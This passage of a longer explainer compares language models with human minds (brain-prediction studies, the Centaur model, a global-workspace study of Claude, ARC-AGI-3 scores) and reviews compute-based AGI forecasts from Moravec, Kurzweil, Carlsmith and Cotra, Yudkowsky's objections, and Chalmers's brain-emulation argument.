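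A better argument for a lasting gap concerns work in which people want the worker to feel something. A grieving man may find a chatbot's words as comforting as a friend's until he remembers that the chatbot doesn't feel sorry for him. If he partly wants someone to feel sorry for him, a machine without experience cannot provide that, however well it chooses its words. Some human work could therefore stay in demand even after machines matched all observable human abilities, just as audiences still watch Magnus Carlsen although Stockfish plays better chess.

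## Do today's AI systems work as human minds do?

Neither materialism nor functionalism predicts whether a thinking machine will work as a human brain does. A bird and an aeroplane are both physical but fly in different ways, and functionalism allows different mechanisms to produce the same ability. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether today's AI systems resemble human minds, and the answer may differ between what the systems can do and how they do it.

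### Predicting brain activity

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers usually test whether the numbers inside the model can predict measurements from a brain scanner. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Suppose that volunteers read 1,000 sentences in a scanner and that the model processes the same sentences. The researchers then do the following:

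1. For each sentence *i*, they record the list of numbers in one layer, *x*ᵢ, and the activity of one brain region, *y*ᵢ.
2. Using most of the sentences, they find the weights *w* that bring *w*·*x*ᵢ as close as possible to *y*ᵢ. This is a linear map, which only multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Large weights tend to fit noise, so researchers often minimise Σ(*y*ᵢ − *w*·*x*ᵢ)² + λ|*w*|², where λ sets a penalty on them.
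3. They use the same weights to predict the region's activity for the sentences they left out.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predictions and the measurements. A correlation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means that the predictions are useless.

Researchers have to leave some sentences out because a map with thousands of weights could fit almost anything, including the scanner's random errors.

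The early results were encouraging. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the firing of neurons in a monkey's visual system. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar result for language in 2021. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that models good at predicting the next word also tended to be good at predicting brain responses to sentences, with GPT-2, an early relative of ChatGPT, doing especially well. Schrimpf and colleagues regarded such models only as simplified approximations of some of what the brain does.

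The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks that results like these have led researchers to claim too much. Two systems can respond to different features of the same picture and still produce matching results. A photograph of an elephant, for example, shows both the animal's outline and its wrinkled grey skin. If a brain responds to the outline and a network responds to the skin, the network will still predict the brain's response to ordinary photographs. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two features by showing people and networks a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People mostly saw a cat, while the networks of the time mostly classified it as an elephant. Larger networks have since come closer to people on this test. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers argues that a good model of human vision has to explain such experiments,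 and says that the networks of the time explained almost none of psychology's findings.

### Centaur

Researchers can also train a model to predict what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built one called Centaur. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and converted the records of 160 psychology experiments into text, including the instructions and every choice each participant made. The records cover about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. The researchers left Llama's parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. They trained these only to predict the participants' choices, not the instructions.

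One of the experiments is a two-step treasure game. A player first picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet, but three times in ten it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure change slowly during the game. Suppose a spaceship takes a player to its less likely planet and she finds treasure. A player who goes by habit will pick the same spaceship again because it led to treasure, while one who plans ahead will pick the other, which is more likely to take her back to that planet. Some people mostly use habit, some mostly plan, and some do both. Binz and colleagues found the same mixture when they let Centaur play by itself.

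Each model's score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Treasure game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
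| A new game with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. The improvement is modest, but Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. The results are also evidence against van Rooij and colleagues' claim that no method could learn human-like behaviour from records in a realistic time. That evidence is limited because the experiments are much simpler than everyday life, and van Rooij and colleagues accept that a method might learn how people behave in simple situations.

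Binz and colleagues then compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people playing the treasure game. For each person and each brain region, they fitted a linear map on two blocks of scanning and tested it on a third. Centaur predicted brain activity better than Llama did, although its training included no brain data. According to Da Pelo and colleagues, its highest correlation was about 0.37, which means it explained roughly 14 per cent of the variation in the measurements. Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict. In a second test, with people reading short sentences, Centaur's average advantage over Llama was only 0.007 and was not statistically significant in any single layer.

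### What Centaur's success leaves open

Da Pelo and colleagues think it is a fallacy to infer human-like processes from a machine's human-like results. In one test of such claims, using their LAPITHS framework, they gave five general-purpose language models information about the rewards in the treasure game, without training them on human choices. These models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good score is easier to get than it looks and does not require a human-like process.

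One weakness of the comparison is that the models were given the rewards available in the current round, which human players could not know before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, hardly better than guessing. They also had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, whereas Binz and colleagues could read Centaur's probabilities directly. The test therefore does not show that an ordinary language model can do what Centaur does, but it supports the more general point about process, because these models scored fairly well using information that no human player had.

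Da Pelo and colleagues also asked language models to predict the activity of 14 brain regions during each decision. The best model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real scans. This figure isn't comparable to Centaur's 0.37, which measures how well changes in a region's activity were predicted. Some brain regions are always more active than others during this game, and the instructions included an example of the usual pattern. A model can score highly by repeating that pattern, just as someone who says every day that Cairo is warmer than Oslo will have a high correlation with the weather records without being able to forecast tomorrow's temperature. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that much of the match may have come from the example. Their result is a good reason to distrust that kind of correlation, but it doesn't undermine Centaur's figure.

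Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with a list of mechanisms that psychologists believe people use in the game. Centaur keeps track of earlier rounds, but it does not adjust its stored numbers after each reward, and its memory does not have the human limit of three or four items. They add that it doesn't work out the value of a spaceship by combining the odds of reaching each planet with the value of what is there. They infer this last difference from the model's general design, not from its internal activity, so it is less secure than the other two, because a network can develop a representation that nobody built into it. Researchers found, for instance, that a language model trained only on written chess moves had developed an internal representation of the board.

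Simple tests of memory and speed provide clearer evidence that Centaur works differently from people. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues, in their own tests, found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from those of humans. Science (2025) reports that critics complained Centaur could recall far more digits than a person can and respond at superhuman speed. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, and this limit affects how they do mental arithmetic or follow directions.

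*Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises the further objection that Centaur could be trained to fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them, and is therefore a model of behaviour without cognition. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices in some economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial player's with only 35 per cent. This shows that its training had made it specific to people, but it does not answer the objection, because a model trained on the artificial player's choices might have predicted those equally well.

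### A workspace inside a language model

Researchers can learn more about how a model works by changing its internal activity and observing the effects. Gurnee and colleagues did this in July 2026 to test whether a model's processing resembles what global workspace theory describes. According to the theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, specialised systems in the brain do most of their work without our awareness. A small selection of information becomes available to all of them at once, and we can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it. Block calls this availability "access consciousness".

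Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. They first looked for internal activity that the model was ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

*J*(ℓ) = E[∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)],

where *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of numbers in layer ℓ at position *t* in the text, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and E is an average over many positions in 1,000 passages. *J*(ℓ) therefore measures how a small change in that layer typically affects the final layer, from which one can calculate the probability of each possible word. Averaging over many passages separates what the model is generally ready to express from what happens to affect the next word in one passage. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting patterns the J-space.

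The researchers found that the model also used these patterns for reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several of the experiments. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, first 9 and then 7 appeared in the J-space, although neither was in the sentence. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello. But it kept writing in fluent Spanish, so whatever produced the Spanish sentences did not depend on that pattern. Suppressing most of the J-space left the model's basic abilities intact but impaired its more flexible reasoning.

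Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that neuroscientists now test, consider this a landmark. They also list important differences from the brain:

- In the brain, signals keep passing back and forth between regions, which sustains the information in the workspace. Within a single step, a language model passes information only forwards through its layers, though each word it produces becomes part of its next input.
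- A stimulus that people become aware of sets off a sudden burst of activity across the brain, whereas one just too weak to notice does not. Later tests found a similar all-or-nothing change in the model when the evidence was ambiguous, but nobody has fully established that it works in the same way.
- The J-space can hold about 25 concepts at once, though many overlap and they may amount to about six separate ideas. Most estimates for human working memory are three or four items.
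- The model has no body, and a conversation does not change its long-term connections.

Independent work would be valuable, because Anthropic made the model and invited the commentary, and Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in the success of their own theory. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and concludes that the finding does not establish whether Claude has subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that any question about experience would remain once we fully understood the workspace. For comparing processes, the experiments that replaced patterns are better evidence than a correlation with brain scans, because they show which internal activity affects which behaviour.

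A model may share this broad organisation with people and still do particular tasks in an unfamiliar way. Anthropic's researchers had earlier traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of connections estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the usual school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That account was mistaken, as people's accounts of how they reached a decision often are.

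### The gap in training

In *The Emergent Mind* (2025), the cognitive scientists James McClelland and Gaurav Suri argue that human and machine intelligence are two versions of one phenomenon, because both brains and artificial networks store knowledge in the strengths of their connections and learn by adjusting them. A Science and Culture preview of a panel discussion with Suri places them mostly among the functionalists but notes that they insist "the mechanisms do matter".

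McClelland and Suri also describe two large differences. Today's AI systems learn from roughly 100,000 times as much text as a person meets in a lifetime, and they learn by backpropagation, which the brain cannot use. Backpropagation works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how each connection should change. The comparison of text makes people look more efficient than they are, because children also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and evolution has already shaped their brains. But McClelland and Suri accept that nobody knows how people learn so efficiently. The difference in efficiency may limit AI performance where examples are scarce, such as in treating a disease that only twelve people have ever had.

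Evidence about how an AI system works helps forecasters mainly to judge how far a test result will generalise. If a student passes a difficult law exam, we can reasonably expect her to follow an argument in a meeting and to remember next week what a client told her, because those abilities usually go together in people. A machine that passed the exam by a different process might lack one of them, so the same score is weaker evidence about its other abilities. It might also have abilities that no lawyer has. If a machine works differently from a human mind, its performance is therefore harder to predict from a few tests, but the difference does not set an upper limit on that performance.

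Similarities between how AI systems and human minds work could bear on whether AGI is feasible. Claude's workspace developed during training without anyone designing it, and Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may both develop one because it is a good way to solve problems that require flexibility. If so, engineers may not need to discover and build in every useful feature of the mind. But one example does not show that training will produce the rest, and it has not yet produced lasting memory.

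### Has human-level intelligence arrived?

Some researchers think the question of feasibility is already out of date. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in February 2026, in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems with general intelligence now exist, as Daily Nous reports in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Their co-authors are the philosopher David Danks and the linguist Leon Bergen, who is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.

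We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, describes their three levels of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, solutions to doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models meet the first two, and that the third can't be necessary for general intelligence because very few people meet it. They also complain that some sceptics respond to every success by predicting failure at the next slightly harder task.

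That complaint is fair, but the expert level also has a problem. People who win olympiad medals can also do many ordinary things that no olympiad tests, such as learning a new job over several months. As with exam results, a medal is weaker evidence of these abilities in a machine than in a person.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because nearly everyone has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, including people who could never pass a doctoral exam. Many definitions of AGI require a machine to do almost all the cognitive work that people do, so a system might meet the first standard but not the second. The blog post's larger objection is to the question itself, and it seems likely that two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether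 to call it AGI.

### ARC-AGI-3

A test is more informative if people find it easy and machines have not practised it. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that grew out of François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games on a coloured grid. Humans have solved all of them. The games come without instructions, so a player has to press buttons, watch what changes, work out the aim and then achieve it. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

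Scores were under 1 per cent in March. In July the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same day.

The two September scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model, passes the model's choices back, and controls what information stays available to the model during the game. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses its score of 62.7 per cent for comparisons with other models. The 99.9 per cent score comes from a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text and other information the model can use at a given moment. The difference between the two scores therefore does not show progress over time.

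The standard score is better for comparing models. But if AGI is a machine that can do certain things, the supporting software is part of the machine, just as an accountant's work includes what she does with a spreadsheet. The higher score then fairly measures what the whole system did, provided that the same software also helps with tasks outside the test, which nobody can tell from the score alone.

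The low scores in March were good evidence that leading models still lacked an ability most adults have, which made Chen and colleagues' conclusion look premature. By September that objection was much weaker. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The foundation's caution is reasonable, since these games do not test whether a system can remember last month's work or run a project with other people. The scores also do not show whether Astra learns a game as a person would.

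## How do forecasters turn the brain into a date?

A forecaster who accepts steps 1 to 3 of the argument holds that physical processes carry out thinking and that a computer can do the same work. The forecaster can then estimate how much computing the brain's work requires and ask when people will be able to afford that much. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP counts total computing, and FLOP/s is the rate per second. A biological quantity used to make such an estimate is called a biological anchor.

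### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than most of the brain. He estimated that a computer would need about 10⁹ calculations per second to match it, and scaled this up to about 10¹³ for the whole brain. The scaling is uncertain, and Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, credits Moravec with a figure ten times higher by the same method.

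Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ calculations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. Hardware reached the second price early. In 2020, Carlsmith reported that one widely used chip cost about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is equivalent to 10¹³ FLOP/s for $1,000.

Moravec's forecast for AI itself is less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as an imaginary dialogue, has Moravec predict human-level AI for about 2010. Several readers disputed that date in the comments. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Moravec had meant between 2010 and 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, checked the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038.

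The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted connections between neurons. In 1999 he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second for each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach this rate by 2023, which did not happen, and he has long forecast human-level AI for 2029. His figure depends heavily on his assumption that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. Carlsmith thinks a typical connection carries a signal only once every one to ten seconds. With that rate and one calculation per signal, Kurzweil's method gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

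Both men knew that a fast enough computer would also need the right software. Moravec thought a lack of computing power was holding AI back, so he expected the software to follow once the hardware was cheap. That expectation is about what engineers would do, and no fact about the brain supports it.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing rate

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than thirty experts for his report on how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. He assumes that a powerful enough computer could do these tasks, so he takes steps 2 and 3 for granted with respect to performance. He does not require the computer to reproduce consciousness.

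He compares four ways of making the estimate:

- The mechanistic method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's cells in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.
- The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose work machines can already do, and scales up, as Moravec did.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply. According to a principle of physics due to Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
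- The communication method compares how much information moves around inside brains and computers. The research group AI Impacts used it to get between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. He estimates that each receives between 0.1 and 1 electrical pulses, or "spikes", per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. The simplest model treats each signal as a single addition that raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per signal to cover complications, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

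A model also has to compute when each neuron fires, and the computing power this takes depends on how much detail the model includes. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard set of equations for the electric currents in a neuron, takes about 120 FLOP for each tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million per second. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Eugene Izhikevich's simpler model produces many of the same firing patterns with about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a very detailed model of one neuron. Running a similar network for every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

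Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He finds 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at under 10 per cent.

### What the estimate leaves out

These figures depend on a rule about which biological details matter. Carlsmith reasons that an event inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. He applies this functionalist idea only to what the brain can do, not to conscious experience. Chirimuuta, who thinks this chemistry matters, would expect the rule to leave out too much.

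The rule still requires a model to include every kind of signal that affects performance, and neurons also signal in ways other than spikes. Carlsmith argues that most of these add little to the total because they are slow, rare or imprecise. For example, neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which can change how whole circuits behave. But a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them, and they drift slowly to large groups of cells. A computer could track them with little computation, even if they are essential to thought.

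Carlsmith is less sure about learning. Brains constantly adjust the strength of their synapses, and nobody knows what rule they follow. In artificial networks, the most common learning method roughly doubles the computing needed for each step. He guesses that learning in the brain also fits within his allowance of 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, but he calls this one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

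There are good reasons to distrust any precise figure. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doubts that a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle there. He also acknowledges that the experts he consulted may have been unusually sympathetic to low estimates.

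Even if the figure for the brain is correct, AGI might need less computing power. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You might work out how many bricks would match the steel, but a better design might need far fewer. He adds that the right software may be very hard to create, so his estimate does not imply that AGI is near.

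### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly estimated the computing needed to run a finished mind. Modern AI systems also need training, which takes much more computing. According to Carlsmith, one image-recognition network used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the cost of training. In Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is not quite the same as AGI, because a system could transform the economy without having every human ability. As Epoch AI explains, she considered six possible answers to how much computing the training would take:

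- For the lifetime anchor, she used the computing that one brain does from birth to the age of 32. She gave this a weight of 5 per cent.
- For three neural-network anchors, she imagined training a network about as powerful as a brain by current methods. They differ in how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. Together they received 65 per cent.
- For the genome anchor, she imagined a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, and a training process that resembles evolution. She gave it 10 per cent.
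- For the evolution anchor, she used all the computing done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. This also received 10 per cent.

She kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

The neural-network anchors need the most explanation. If a network runs at *F* FLOP per second, learns from *N* examples, and needs *H* seconds of experience for each example, training takes

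*C* = *F* × *H* × *N*.

Yudkowsky gives Cotra's figures as about 10¹⁶ for *F* and 10¹³ for *N*. If each example takes one second, as when a model guesses the next word, the total is 10²⁹ FLOP. If each takes a million seconds, or about twelve days, the total is 10³⁵ FLOP. A system learning to manage a building project might need the longer examples, because the effects of a bad decision can take days to show up.

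To turn these totals into dates, Cotra estimated when someone could pay for that much computing. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of American economic output.

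These rates determine how far an error in the anchor shifts the forecast date. If algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, the three trends together give 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings per year, so affordable computation grows tenfold relative to the requirement in about 2.6 years. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain's computing rate therefore shifts the date by about eight years, or about twelve if spending has stopped growing. The choice between anchors matters far more. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor, a difference of 43 years even at the faster rate.

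Cotra combined the anchors into a median date of 2052 for when training transformative AI would become affordable, with a range from 2036 to 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. Two of her reasons, neither based on a new measurement of the brain, were that she had come to think AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about the rest, and that training on short examples seemed more promising than before.

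### What happened when training passed the lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's central rate a brain does

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

by the end of that time. This was affordable when Cotra wrote. At Carlsmith's chip price, about a hundred chips costing $1 million in all could have done it in three years if they had run at full speed throughout.

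Training runs have since gone well past 10²⁴. Published estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The comparison changes with the brain's assumed rate:

| Brain's rate (FLOP/s) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | GPT-4's training as a multiple | Grok 4's training as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
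| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

Grok 4 therefore exceeds the lifetime anchor across the whole range Carlsmith finds plausible. Yet neither system was an undisputed AGI. If Carlsmith's range is right, a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough by itself to produce one, at least with the methods OpenAI and xAI used.

The simplest version of the forecast therefore fails, but this doesn't count against materialism. Evolution shaped the organisation of a newborn's brain, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computation that took. Children also learn from different experience than AI systems do, and apparently by a different method. AI systems trained with more computation and far more text than a child receives still lack some of what the child learns, which suggests that the method of learning matters a great deal.

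The result also doesn't change Cotra's forecast much, because she gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 per cent. If a forecaster dropped that anchor and scaled up the others proportionally, the total weight on the neural-network anchors would rise from 65 per cent to about 68. The result does not show that AGI requires vastly more than 10²⁴ FLOP either, since someone may yet find a method that uses computing as efficiently as a child's brain does.

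### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks biological anchors are almost useless for predicting when AGI will arrive. He argues that its arrival depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have good graphs of the available computing, but none of the relevant knowledge, and they don't know how far each advance would reduce the computing required. He argues that the brain is evidence only of how much computing evolution's design needs, and that engineers will use a different design.

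He compares the brain's computation to its energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, so matching the brain's FLOP/s is no more significant than matching its wattage.

The comparison works against anyone who treats the brain's rate as a threshold, but it goes too far. AI researchers have repeatedly found that systems improve when trained with more computation, whereas nobody has found that a chip becomes more capable just by wasting more electricity. Computation is therefore a better guide to progress than energy, even if we can't tell from the brain how much computation AGI will take.

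Yudkowsky's historical argument is stronger. When Moravec wrote, programmers mostly wrote an AI program and then ran it, and few expected to use a billion times as much computing on training as on a single use. Yudkowsky says Moravec could not have foreseen the shift to training on that scale, and that forecasters in 2020 could not foresee the next change either. He also cites a law, which he credits to Charles Platt, that any AI forecast will put AI about thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 median fits this law well, but her revised date of 2040 was only eighteen years away when she gave it.

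Yudkowsky is a materialist, so none of this comes from doubt that the mind is physical. In the same essay, he expects AGI to arrive eventually because human brains show that the problem has a solution. He also thinks that people could build a mind that uses less computation than a brain does, and that Cotra's dates were probably too late. He and Cotra could agree on steps 1 to 3 and still disagree about whether those steps help predict the year AGI will arrive.

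### Replies to Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had mistaken the purpose of Cotra's report. Karnofsky used it to set rough bounds on the date, not to predict how engineers would build AGI. He reasoned that if training a brain-sized network would produce AGI and will be affordable by some year, AGI is likely by that year, and a cheaper method would only make it arrive sooner.

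Yudkowsky had considered this reply in his essay and said it assumes that the compute-heavy method would work at all, which he doubted. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also changed how they train them, so these models don't cleanly test his guess. His logical point stands, because an amount of computation can serve as an upper bound only if using that much would produce the result.

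In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, defended the emphasis on computing. The computing available for AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on it had grown by only a few. He argued that hardware had therefore probably contributed more to progress than added researchers, and that forecasters should give it the most attention.

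Chess offers a way to check this. Christiano reported experiments that compared old and new chess programs on old and new hardware. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used. Modern hardware could have cut the cost of the computing needed to win to less than a thousandth of what the winner spent. By this measure, hardware mattered more. But software looked far more important for matching a program from 2015, because the old programs could hardly reach that level however much computing they had.

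The chess results support both sides. Shulman is right that computing drives much of the progress, and Yudkowsky is right that a new method can achieve what no affordable amount of computing could achieve with an old one. Yudkowsky's point is a particular problem for Cotra, who assumes that algorithms improve steadily. Ahuja and Schmidt, who reviewed the evolution anchor in 2023, note that her framework estimates the computing needed with the designs and algorithms of 2020. She then halves that figure every two or three years to get a later year's requirement, which works only if progress is fairly smooth.

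### Anchors in 2025 and 2026

Biological anchors have since become less important. Most prominent forecasts from 2025 and 2026 start from trends in what AI systems can do. The anchors are now used mainly in economic models that need a figure for how much computing machines would require to do all human work. GATE, a model of AI and economic growth released in 2025, lets users choose that figure.

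One reason for the change is that the anchors no longer narrow the answer much. In 2020 the largest training runs still used less compute than the lifetime anchor, so passing it was a future milestone. Grok 4's training used 500 times as much compute as that anchor, but the evolution anchor was still about 2 × 10¹⁴ times higher than Grok 4's total. Cotra's other anchors lie between the lifetime and evolution anchors, but their values depend mostly on how engineers train networks, which studying the brain cannot settle.

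## What do brain emulation and evolution show about feasibility?

Brains show that matter can think, but not that people can build something that thinks. David Chalmers offers two arguments that they can. The first is that engineers could copy a brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that people should be able to do on purpose what evolution did without foresight.

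### Chalmers's emulation argument

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Chalmers argues as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Unless something stops people from using that capacity, there will therefore be human-level AI before long.

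"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every other organ of the body appears to be a machine too. The third premise is almost true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation would behave roughly as the original brain did.

Materialism supports the first premise but not the second, on which the argument mostly depends. Chalmers gives two reasons for the second premise. One is that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes, and therefore any machine made of them, as closely as we like. Even if true, this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. His other reason is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no apparent limit. But steady progress can be slow, and Chalmers thought most neuroscientists would find Kurzweil's dates for emulation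 too optimistic.

### Which details can an emulation leave out?

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what would have to be true for the second premise to hold. They drew on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in Oxford the year before. Their main assumptions are:

- A computer can calculate the brain's activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour.
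- Engineers need to understand the brain's components and how they interact, but not how the whole produces intelligence.
- Some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain is enough. They call this scale separation.
- Scientists can understand the components at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- A computer that people could really build can run the model.
- The model needs only the brain and some parts of the body.

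"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" calls physicalism "a convenient but not necessary assumption", because some non-physicalist theories also allow an emulation to have a mind. Its argument needs multiple realizability, the view that different physical systems can have the same mental states, only for the claim that the emulation would have experiences. The claim that an emulation could do a person's job does not depend on any strong view about the mind.

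The feasibility of brain emulation depends most on scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behavior can be predicted without tracking its small-scale details. Physicists can predict a laser's beam from a few large-scale quantities without following how each atom interacts with light. In turbulent water, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves them out makes wrong predictions. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* gives the example of a program that lets people play old Nintendo games on an ordinary computer. The program has to reproduce what the console does with each bit, but it can ignore the quality of the silicon in the original chips.

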